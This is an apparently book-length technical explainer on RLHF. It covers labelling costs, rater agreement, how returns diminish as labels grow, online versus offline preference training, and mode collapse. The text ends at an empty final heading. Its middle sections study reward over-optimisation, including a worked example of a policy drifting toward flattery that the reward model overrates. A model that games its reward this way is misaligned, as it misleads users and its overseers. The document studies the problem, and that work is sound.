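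Text takes longer to judge. The training set of Stiennon and colleagues took "thousands of labeler hours". Raters first wrote down what they understood from each of two summaries without seeing the original post, then read the post and marked their preference on a nine-point scale. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 5,000 hours, each label took roughly two to five minutes. At the same minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, a label would cost 22 to 56 cents, at least 30 times the price of an Atari label.

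At that pace, a million labels would take 31,000 to 77,000 hours and cost $220,000 to $560,000 in wages. That cost is within the range of data budgets Lambert describes. The estimate is rough because wages vary by country and skill, and a long conversation takes longer to read than two short summaries. It also leaves out recruitment, training and the researchers' time. Computing was expensive too, since reinforcement learning on the larger summarisation model took about 320 GPU-days.

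### How often raters agree

Two people guessing at random would agree on half of all pairs. The raters who produced InstructGPT's training labels agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of them agreed 77.3% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found 72% agreement among their raters.

Agreement in the summarisation project ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters and two similar summaries from the same policy, to about 85%, for the best raters and the easiest pairs. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on one set of comparisons, but about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from details that one reader missed, although discussion can also make people conform.

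Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%. The raters they hired matched them on only 46% of summaries and 38% of sentiment choices. Raters can consistently apply a different standard from the one the researchers intended, so high agreement between them does not guarantee useful labels.

Comparisons also become harder as the model improves. *Llama 2* reports that the share of pairs that raters called nearly equal rose sharply from batch to batch, because newer models more often gave two good responses. Later labels are therefore likely to be noisier, even if the raters have become more skilled.

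### How many repeat labels settle one comparison?

Suppose that two raters agree on 70% of pairs, and that a developer wants to be 95% sure which response in a pair is better. We need some assumptions. One response really is better, every rater picks it with the same probability $p$, raters judge independently, and all pairs are equally hard. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

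$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.7,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.816$. One label therefore identifies the better response about 82% of the time. If $n$ raters vote and $n$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

This is 91.1% for three labels and 95.4% for five, so the developer needs five. (If 70% were instead the chance that a single rater picks the better response, it would take about 15.)

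The developer can save labels by stopping as soon as one response leads by two votes. This happens the first time a pair of votes agrees. Each pair has a 70% chance of agreeing, so the process takes $2/0.7$, or about 2.9, labels on average. The leading response is then the better one 95.2% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues provide a partial check on these assumptions. A single rater in their training data matched the researchers 72% of the time. If researchers and raters are equally accurate, the formula predicts that a majority of three raters would match a researcher 78% of the time, and they measured 77%. The prediction is close, but these figures average over easy and hard pairs. If agreement on some pairs is 65%, the developer needs nine labels instead of five, and if it is 55%, the developer needs about 25.

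When the goal is to fit a reward model, labeling the same pair repeatedly to settle which response is better is rarely the best use of a budget. If both responses are equally likely to be better, one label with 82% accuracy gives about 0.31 bits of information about which is better. Five labels on five separate pairs give about 1.56 bits, while five on the same pair can give at most one bit. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per pair for much the same reason. They also found that discarding low-confidence labels made the reward model worse, and that leaving out raters with poor agreement did not help.

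### What more labels buy

On simple tasks, additional labels can stop helping after a few thousand. Ziegler and colleagues trained policies for the two style tasks on different numbers of human choices. Raters from the same pool that supplied the training labels then compared the results. The policy trained on 5,000 choices won 48% of comparisons against the one trained on 20,000 for sentiment, and 47% for descriptiveness. Quality fell clearly only with fewer than 5,000 choices.

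The results for summaries were too noisy to show a clear trend. On Reddit posts, the policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the 15,000-label policy in 79% of comparisons but lost to the 30,000-label policy in 60%. On news articles, the 60,000-label policy beat the 30,000-label policy and narrowly lost to the 15,000-label policy. Training runs vary a good deal by chance, and repeating each run with new human labels would have been expensive.

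Stiennon and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy directly, which avoids the randomness of policy training. They trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and tested how often each predicted the raters' choices on new pairs. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, compared with 1.8% for each doubling of the reward model's size. If these figures are percentage points and the trend continued, a gain of five points would take 23 times as many labels, or about 1.5 million comparisons instead of 64,832.

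The noise in human labels also limits the measured accuracy of a reward model. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a model that always identified the better response would match only about 84% of individual labels from InstructGPT's raters. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters whose labels were in their training data, and 69.6% of choices by other raters. They predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would, which is still below the 84% limit. Reward-model accuracy is only a partial guide to the quality of the policy, which also depends on whether the policy can generate good responses for the reward model to score.

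Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained more than 20 models with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters on a mixture of chat, mathematics and code. They varied the number of responses per prompt, the number of prompts, and the sizes of the reward model and the policy. Most of the gains were small:

- **Responses per prompt.** With PPO and the smaller reward model, four responses per prompt raised the average score on five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3, and sixteen raised it to 53.0. With the larger reward model, going from four to sixteen added only 0.1 points. On a chat benchmark, scores fell when the policy trained on sixteen.
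- **Prompts.** The researchers collected more than 200,000 prompts for policy training. Scores on mathematics and coding rose quickly and then levelled off, although the reward model's scores kept climbing.
- **Policy size.** With the same reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

The study did not vary the number of human preference labels. Its closest experiment varied the training data for a reward model on mathematics, using up to 11,000 questions with 5 to 40 solutions each. More data helped, and for the same total number of solutions, adding questions helped more than adding solutions per question. But those labels recorded whether a solution was correct, not which of two chat responses a person preferred. Asghari and colleagues cite the study as evidence that large increases in preference data bring little improvement,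 but its design is too narrow to support that conclusion. The small returns it found were mainly from increasing sampled responses, prompts and model size.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, in one experiment, raising the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered the policy's overall performance. It attributes the drop to a shortage of good prompts. Like most of the experiments by Hou and colleagues, this one shows that more training material can fail to help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of additional human labels.

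Asghari and colleagues vary the number of labels from a simulated rater and plot the policy's win rate against it. They recommend a logarithmic axis, where each doubling covers the same distance, because an ordinary axis hides differences between methods. They also project that standard offline training would need a billion labels to match their own method with a million. This projection goes far beyond the 200,000 labels they tested. For standard methods with human raters, the direct evidence still comes mainly from the two summarisation projects and the style tasks, which are narrow and used models that are now old. This evidence suggests diminishing returns, but developers cannot use it to predict how much another 100,000 labels would improve a modern assistant.

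### Why the counts are hard to compare

Label counts are hard to compare partly because a single judgement can be a choice between two clips, a choice of the best of four story endings, or a ranking of nine responses, depending on the dataset. Choosing the best of four shows that the rater prefers it to each of the other three, so the 60,000 choices collected by Ziegler and colleagues contain 180,000 comparisons if we count each pair, as InstructGPT's researchers did. Those comparisons are not independent, and the raters made them in much less time than 180,000 separate judgements would take.

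Projects also differ in which labels they count. Ziegler and colleagues include labels used to measure progress during training and repeated labels used to measure agreement. Stiennon and colleagues report 64,832 comparisons for their main dataset, but *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), which reanalyses the public release, counts 92,842 in the training portion and another 84,625 in the validation portion. The larger totals include a later batch and comparisons used mainly for evaluation, so the same project can appear to have used almost three times as many labels.

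The number of labels needed also depends on the starting model and the goal. Stiennon and colleagues began with a larger model that had already learned to summarise from human examples, whereas most of the summarisation policies in Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 project started without that training. With a simulated rater, Ziegler and colleagues needed 20,000 to 60,000 choices to do nearly as well as training directly on the rater's hidden reward. But training on 5,000 human choices produced a cheerful style that the same pool of raters preferred to the original model's 88% of the time.

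Finally, a published total is the number of labels a project collected, which may be more than it needed. In a style task from Ziegler and colleagues, 5,000 choices worked about as well as 20,000. If they had reported only their largest style experiment, the table would list 20,000.

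## How does the choice of which responses to sample affect the learned policy?

Each label compares only two responses, so the value of a labelling budget depends on which responses raters see. Preference training samples responses at two stages. In the first stage, raters label pairs of responses, and the reward model fitted to those labels is accurate mainly on similar responses. Comparisons between one-paragraph answers, for example, provide little information about how to score a two-page answer. In the second stage, the policy generates responses for the reward model to score, and training can directly reinforce only those, even if raters would have preferred others.

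### Temperature and truncation

The simplest way to change the sampling distribution is to change the temperature $T$. The sampler raises every token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. At a temperature of 1.5, these become about 0.79, 0.17 and 0.04, so the rarest token comes up about once in 25 draws instead of once in 100. At a temperature of 0.5, it comes up about once in 8,000 draws.

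Temperature applies at every token, so high temperatures are risky for long responses. If tokens that would ruin the response have a total probability of 0.1% at each step, a 300-token response has a 74% chance of avoiding them all. If a higher temperature raises that total to 0.5%, the chance falls to 22%. This may be why a higher temperature hurt Kiegeland and Kreutzer's translations of unfamiliar texts.

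Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In the example above, top-k with $k = 2$ drops the least probable token, and top-p with $p = 0.9$ leaves only the most probable one.

Truncated sampling produces cleaner text, but it also affects what training can learn. Suppose the policy gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$, while the truncated sampler draws it with probability $q_i$. The average push that REINFORCE gives to the token's logit is then

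$$q_i r_i - p_i \sum_j q_j r_j.$$

For an excluded token, $q_i$ is zero. If the token has a probability of 0.01 and the permitted tokens earn 0.9 on average, the push is −0.009, whether the excluded token would have earned 0 or 2. Subtracting the permitted tokens' average reward as a baseline stops the token's probability from falling, but it still can't rise unless the network generalises from other contexts. Truncation also makes PPO's comparison of new and old token probabilities wrong if the program samples from the truncated distribution but records the full one.

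### Restricting and grouping tokens

NLPO (Ramamurthy et al., 2022) makes truncation part of the training algorithm. It adds to PPO a second copy of the policy, which is updated only periodically. At each step, the policy can sample only from the copy's top-p tokens, which removes most of the absurd options. An excluded token can become available later if the policy gives it more probability, but until then the policy cannot sample any good response that needs it.

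MA-RLHF (2024) treats several consecutive tokens as one action. If each action covers five tokens, a 300-token response has 60 actions instead of 300, so PPO has fewer decisions over which to spread the reward given at the end. This can help the policy learn more from each sampled response, but the model still draws each token from the same probabilities, so grouping doesn't make rare responses any more likely to appear.

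### Fixed and fresh responses with the same labels

Engineers can train the policy directly on a fixed set of labelled pairs, as in DPO, or fit a reward model to the pairs and use it to score fresh responses from the policy as it changes. Studies that compare these approaches usually call training on fresh responses "online", although it uses no new labels.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline algorithms on four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chat Arena, where people compare chatbots side by side. An 11-billion-parameter preference model acted as the simulated rater and relabelled every pair. The policies and the preference model that scored fresh responses each had 770 million parameters. Both approaches used IPO, a relative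 of DPO that pushes the policy toward a fixed gap between the winning and losing responses. They differed only in where the responses came from.

On all four datasets, training on fresh responses reached a higher peak win rate. It also generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The advantage was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. This happened even though the researchers tried several learning rates, penalty weights and training lengths for offline training, and only one group of settings for training on fresh responses. They then tested five possible explanations:

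| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh responses are more varied | Save all the responses from an online run, shuffle them and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on Chat Arena |
| The fixed responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the finished online policy | Slightly better than the starting model, but still a low win rate |
| Policies judge pairs less accurately than preference models | Compare policies' accuracy at judging pairs with their win rates | Preference models judged better, but a policy's accuracy did not predict its win rate |
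| The loss function causes the gap | Train only on the winner of each pair | The gap remained, except on Chat Arena |
| The policies are too small | Repeat with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters | The gap shrank slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative because it uses exactly the responses and labels that produced the better policy and changes only their order. After shuffling, many of the responses no longer resemble what the policy generates at that point in training. A little shuffling did no harm, but performance eventually fell as the researchers shuffled more. Offline training also worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model than when both came from later policies. A policy seems to learn most from comparisons between responses it might currently generate.

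On Chat Arena, offline training matched training on fresh responses when the policy trained only on winning responses, and did slightly better at high KL divergences. Tang and colleagues suggest that imitating the winners may be enough on that dataset. They also cite Tajwar and colleagues, who found no clear gain from fresh responses when the responses the reward model scored highest already lay within the range of the fixed data.

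### What fresh responses add

One weakness of offline training is that its loss isn't computed on the responses the policy generates. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 50% each and almost never generates C. Raters like A and B equally. DPO trains only on pairs of A and B, and its loss depends on how their probabilities have changed relative to each other. A policy that generates A and B 50% of the time each has the same loss as one that generates each 5% of the time and C 90% of the time. Something similar may happen in practice. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the winning responses in the dataset became less probable during training, especially offline, so probability must have moved to other responses.

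Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use a three-response example of this kind to prove that DPO can fail when coverage is poor. They measure coverage by the largest ratio between a policy's probability for a response and the reference model's:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C.$$

For DPO, this bound has to hold for every possible policy, whereas for training on fresh responses it has to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. In both cases, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. If $C$ is ten times as large, $\varepsilon$ has to be a hundred times smaller to give the same guarantee.

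The weaker requirement is enough because training on fresh responses can enforce the KL penalty. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, moving away from the reference model can raise the average score by at most $2R$. The best policy under the penalty therefore has a KL divergence of at most $2R/\beta$ from the reference model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ can still be very large within that limit, so the theorem explains why offline training is more fragile but doesn't predict the size of the gap.

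To keep the policy close to the reference model, HyPO adds a KL penalty to DPO and calculates it on fresh, unlabelled responses. On a summarisation task, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger. HyPO's win rate was still lower than PPO's, so keeping the policy close to the reference model probably explains only part of PPO's advantage.

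In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why a separate reward model should help. They prove that training with or without one produces the same policy if the policy and the reward model can represent the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

They tested whether a gap appears anyway by using the DPO loss for both approaches on a summarisation task. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. Training on these pairs beat offline DPO with the same original labels and number of updates, and it also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO. The method made better use of the same labels but needed more computing to sample the responses.

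Choosing the best and worst of $n$ responses gives a clearer contrast than drawing two at random. If rewards follow a normal distribution, two random responses differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. The best and worst of 8 differ by 2.85, and the best and worst of 25 by 3.93. Each additional response widens the gap by less, and picking extreme scores also tends to pick the reward model's largest mistakes.

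Swamy and colleagues think fresh responses help because judging a response is easier to learn than writing one. In their example of a maze, a learner can judge a route if it knows only that the route should reach the exit without passing through walls, but to find a route it needs to know which way to turn at every point. With few labels, it may therefore be easier to learn a good reward model and then search for responses it scores highly than to learn the policy directly.

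Some of their results support this. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Nearly tripling the number of training pairs by adding prompts barely helped, so the quantity of fresh responses doesn't seem to explain the gain. In one experiment where all the labelled pairs came from the starting model, a round of training on fresh responses from that model only matched offline DPO, although another round on top of the finished DPO policy still helped. These experiments used short summaries, and the gain may differ on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

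### Responses that the reward model overrates

A frozen reward model creates a different problem because it overrates some responses and underrates others, and training shifts the policy toward those with high scores, including the overrated ones. Suppose true rewards and the reward model's errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. On average, the best-scoring of 25 responses will then score 2.78 standard deviations of true reward above the mean, but half of that will be error, so its true reward will be only 1.39 above the mean.

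In this example, a higher score still means a higher true reward on average. In practice, the true reward can start to fall as the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a simulated rater. They fitted smaller reward models to its labels and optimised against those, either with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the simulated rater's rose and then fell.

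If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the simulated rater's average score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n sampling, the score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, where it equals $a^2/(4b)$, so halving $b$ doubles both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs. For PPO, the score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$.

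More labels raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000 labels. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but going over the same labels four times instead of once made no difference. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for how $a$ and $b$ change with the number of labels. The PPO runs that varied the number of labels used a reward model with only 12 million parameters.

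In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not change the true reward at any given KL divergence, so it worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

DPO has the same problem even though it trains no separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the PPO formula also describes how win rates change as DPO and similar methods move away from the reference model. The fixed labels only partly reflect what raters want, and a policy can fit them too closely. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, win rates rose and then fell with both offline training and training on fresh responses.

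Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide the missing formula for labels. They find that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of labels and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The reasoning is fairly simple. $M$ labels can involve at most $2M$ responses, and the labels give no reason to favour any other response. The best a learner can do is pick the best of those $2M$ responses. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of that many draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm.

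If the gain is exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 1,000 labels to a million increases it by only 41%. The formula also suggests letting the policy move further as the number of labels grows, by about 0.7 in KL divergence for each doubling. Moving less than this gives up some of the possible gain, while moving further risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 labels from a simulated rater, a 70-billion-parameter model. The formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the best gain they achieved, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy. Their theory also assumes that all pairs are chosen before anything is learned about the rewards, so these diminishing returns may not apply when new labels compare responses from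 an improving policy.

### New labels on current responses

As a policy trains against a frozen reward model, its responses become less like the ones that raters labelled. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model's accuracy on the policy's responses fell during training. Labelling current responses can correct this because the new labels concentrate on those the policy has started to produce more often.

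Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference model's responses contains flattery. Raters' preferences correspond to a reward 1 lower for these responses than for plain ones, but the reward model scores them 1 higher. If we draw pairs from the reference model, about one pair in 500 compares a flattering response with a plain one, so it takes about 10,000 labels to get 20 such comparisons. Now suppose we train the policy on the reward model's scores until half its responses contain flattery. If we draw pairs from this policy, about half of them compare the two kinds of response, so 20 comparisons take only about 40 labels. The reward model predicts that flattery will win about 15 of the 20, but raters choose it about 5 times. Refitting the reward model to these labels reduces the error.

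Rating samples from the current policy corrects the reward model's errors less well when the model underrates responses. The policy generates those responses less and less, so raters rarely see them and the error remains. In the worst case, the policy never generates them.

### Which two responses to compare

When new labels are collected throughout training, each pair can contain two responses from the current policy, or one from the policy and one from the reference model. Comparing the policy with the reference model tests whether training has improved the responses. Comparing two responses from the policy shows which kind it should produce more often, but provides little information if they are nearly identical. Xiong and colleagues use both kinds of pair, and when both responses come from the policy, they pair the best with the worst.

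Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) analyse how the choice of responses affects the speed of learning in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO adjusts the policy according to the difference between predicted and actual preference probabilities. The logistic function that converts reward gaps into these probabilities is steepest when the two rewards are equal and flattens as they move apart. The same error in the reward gap therefore produces a weaker correction when one response is much better than the other. Sampling such pairs more often compensates for the weaker correction.

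In an idealised setting with a separate parameter for each response and no noise, Shi and colleagues prove that the error after $T$ updates is at most $0.588^T$ if the program draws pairs uniformly, and $0.611^{2^T - 1}$ if it uses their mixture. After five updates, these bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000002. With noisy updates, they prove only that the error falls to roughly the level of the noise.

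Their practical version combines ordinary pairs from the policy with pairs whose two responses come from different distributions. One distribution is proportional to $\pi^{3/2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1/2}$, which exaggerates the changes made by training, and the other is proportional to $\pi^{1/2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2}$, which partly reverses them. For example, if training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, its weights in the two distributions are 0.8 and 0.2 before rescaling.

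Shi and colleagues compared four ways of drawing pairs on two datasets. In each round, every method generated new pairs for the same prompts, and a reward model acting as the simulated rater scored both responses. The table gives each policy's win rate against the reference model on test prompts:

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF, round 2 | Safe-RLHF, round 3 | Iterative-Prompt, round 2 | Iterative-Prompt, round 3 |
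|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 70.4% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 71.0% | 78.3% | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.3% | 82.1% |
| Shi and colleagues' mixture | 71.9% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 84.4% |

By the third round, drawing both responses from the current policy gave a win rate 4.5 to 5 points higher than drawing both from the reference model. The choice among the other methods mattered less. Pairs with one response from each model led in the second round on Iterative-Prompt but fell behind in the third. The mixture finished 2.4 points ahead of ordinary policy pairs on Safe-RLHF and 0.9 points ahead on Iterative-Prompt, but the 0.9-point lead is within the variation between training runs. The same reward model scored the training pairs and determined the win rates, so these results don't show whether people would notice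 the differences.

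## Why do trained models give a narrower range of responses?

Choosing good pairs to compare works only if the policy still generates different kinds of response, and preference training tends to reduce that variety. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same joke each time. Part of the narrowing follows from the training objective and would happen even with unlimited labels and compute. Raters' preference for familiar text and the training algorithms narrow the range further.

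### The policy that maximises the objective

For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

To find the policy that maximises it, we can move the reward inside the logarithm. Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$,

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

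The values in the denominator don't generally add up to 1. If we divide them by their sum, $Z$, they become a probability distribution $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$. It multiplies the reference model's odds between any two responses by $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$.

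Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, the first has a reward 0.2 higher, and β is 0.05. The factor is $e^{0.2/0.05} = e^4$, or about 55, so the first response ends up with 98% of their combined probability. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.2 means that raters prefer the first response only 55% of the time. With β at 1, the policy would have matched the raters' split.

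If the two responses have the same reward, the factor is 1, so their odds stay the same as under the reference model. A response that was three times as probable as an equally good alternative stays three times as probable, whatever β is.

The penalty may not prevent mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that it does, because $\pi^*$ gives some probability to every response that the reference model could generate, but that probability can be too small to matter. With β at 0.05, a response whose reward is 1 lower than another's has its odds relative to that response divided by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, although 27% of raters would still prefer it.

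*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. Two outcomes with rewards of 6 and 5 would then have probabilities of 55% and 45%. This method is hard to apply to rewards learned from comparisons, because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 100 to both rewards would leave the predicted choices unchanged but move the policy to almost 50–50.

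### Raters' preference for familiar text

Equally good responses keep their odds only if raters also judge them to be equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour typical text, because people tend to like what is familiar and easy to read. They use the reference model's log-probability to measure how typical a response is and, apart from a noise term, write the reward as

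$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and odds of 3 to 1 between two equally good responses become 9 to 1. If α is four times β, the same odds become 243 to 1. The bias acts like a lower sampling temperature. It matters most for requests such as jokes and stories, where many responses are about equally good and typicality determines which ones the model favors.

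To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a public dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. The response with the higher probability under a pretrained model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 using one pretrained model and 0.65 using another.

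These estimates are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α using the log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.0057 in the formula. With β at 0.05, this gives an exponent of about 1.1, whereas inserting 0.57 directly gives 12.4. Two equally correct responses can also differ in clarity, and clear text is often more predictable, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for clarity.

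*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more labels would not remove the bias, since a perfectly fitted reward model would reproduce it. It also finds that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently narrow the output. Depending on the model and the dataset, a fine-tuned model can be more varied than its training examples.

### Variety before and after preference training

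In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared the stages of the standard pipeline. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and then trained it with PPO, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They also tested best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model.

For each of 500 posts, the researchers generated 16 summaries and measured how much they differed in wording, meaning and logical content. After PPO, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, but about as varied in logical content as before. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model but did not make summaries of different posts more alike, so the reward model alone cannot explain that effect.

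The narrower model's summaries won more comparisons than the supervised model's when GPT-4 simulated the human rater. This held for both Reddit posts and news articles, which the model had not trained on. In a separate test of instruction following, preference-trained models handled unfamiliar multi-step requests much better than supervised models did. Preliminary tests found no meaningful loss of variety in the instruction-following models, but Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures, which suit short texts, could not detect a loss in long answers.

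They then varied β from 0.01 to 1. A larger β should keep the policy closer to the more varied supervised model, but summaries of the same post became less varied as β rose, and their quality generally fell. The formula for $\pi^*$ describes a perfectly optimised policy, which PPO probably did not reach.

### Narrowing during training

Training can narrow a policy even when the reward doesn't favor any response, as Choshen and colleagues found with a constant reward. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces a similar effect to PPO's limits on how far a token's probability can move. With random rewards, the limit on increases lowers entropy and the limit on decreases raises it. With a 20% cap on increases, a token with a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96 before it stops contributing to the update, but a token at 0.01 can rise only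 to 0.012. Common tokens can therefore gain much more probability from one batch than rare ones.

With informative rewards, the effect on entropy depends on which tokens do well. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If the common token earns more and rises to 0.95, entropy falls to 0.20. If the rare token earns more and rises to 0.2, entropy grows to 0.50. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this as

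$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\; \pi(a)\,A(a)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A(a)$ is the advantage of option $a$, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The derivation assumes a separate parameter for each option. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance closely followed the fall in entropy and stayed positive throughout training. It was larger on easy prompts, where the model's favourite responses are usually right.

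Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families on mathematics and coding problems, without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Accuracy $R$ and the average entropy per token $H$ followed the curve

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.7, for example, accuracy is 37% at an entropy of 0.5 and 48% at 0.1, and it cannot exceed 50%, its value when the entropy reaches zero. Three different training algorithms produced the same curve. A curve fitted to the first 36 training steps of a family of models predicted their final accuracy to within about 0.5 percentage points on mathematics and 1.9 on coding.

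The close fit doesn't prove that losing entropy causes the gain in accuracy, since both change as training proceeds. When the researchers controlled entropy directly, they found no link between the level they set and performance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports an even clearer exception. One training method drove entropy close to zero early on, but its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71% of the problems in a standard mathematics test.

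### Fewer informative comparisons

A narrow policy makes later labels less useful. Suppose a policy produces two kinds of response, and raters need to compare one of each for us to learn which kind they prefer. If the kinds have probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, a random pair contains both with probability $2p(1-p)$. Out of 1,000 labelled pairs, about 500 contain both kinds when the split is 50–50, but only about 39 do when it is 98–2, even though raters have to read all 1,000 pairs in either case.

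Generating more responses can make up for some of this. A program could sample until it has one response of each kind and show a rater only that pair. At a 98–2 split, this takes about 50 responses on average, compared with three at 50–50. The program also needs a way to detect when two responses differ in a way that matters, and it can't show the rater a kind of response that the policy never produces.

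The policy update has the same problem. With eight responses per prompt, 85% of groups from the 98–2 policy contain only the common kind, compared with 0.4% from the 50–50 policy. If the reward depends only on the kind of response, all eight responses in those groups get the same reward, so GRPO can't learn from them. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* describes a similar failure in a run on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. By then nearly all the answers were wrong, so most groups had no differences in reward that the model could learn from.

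### Does training find anything new?

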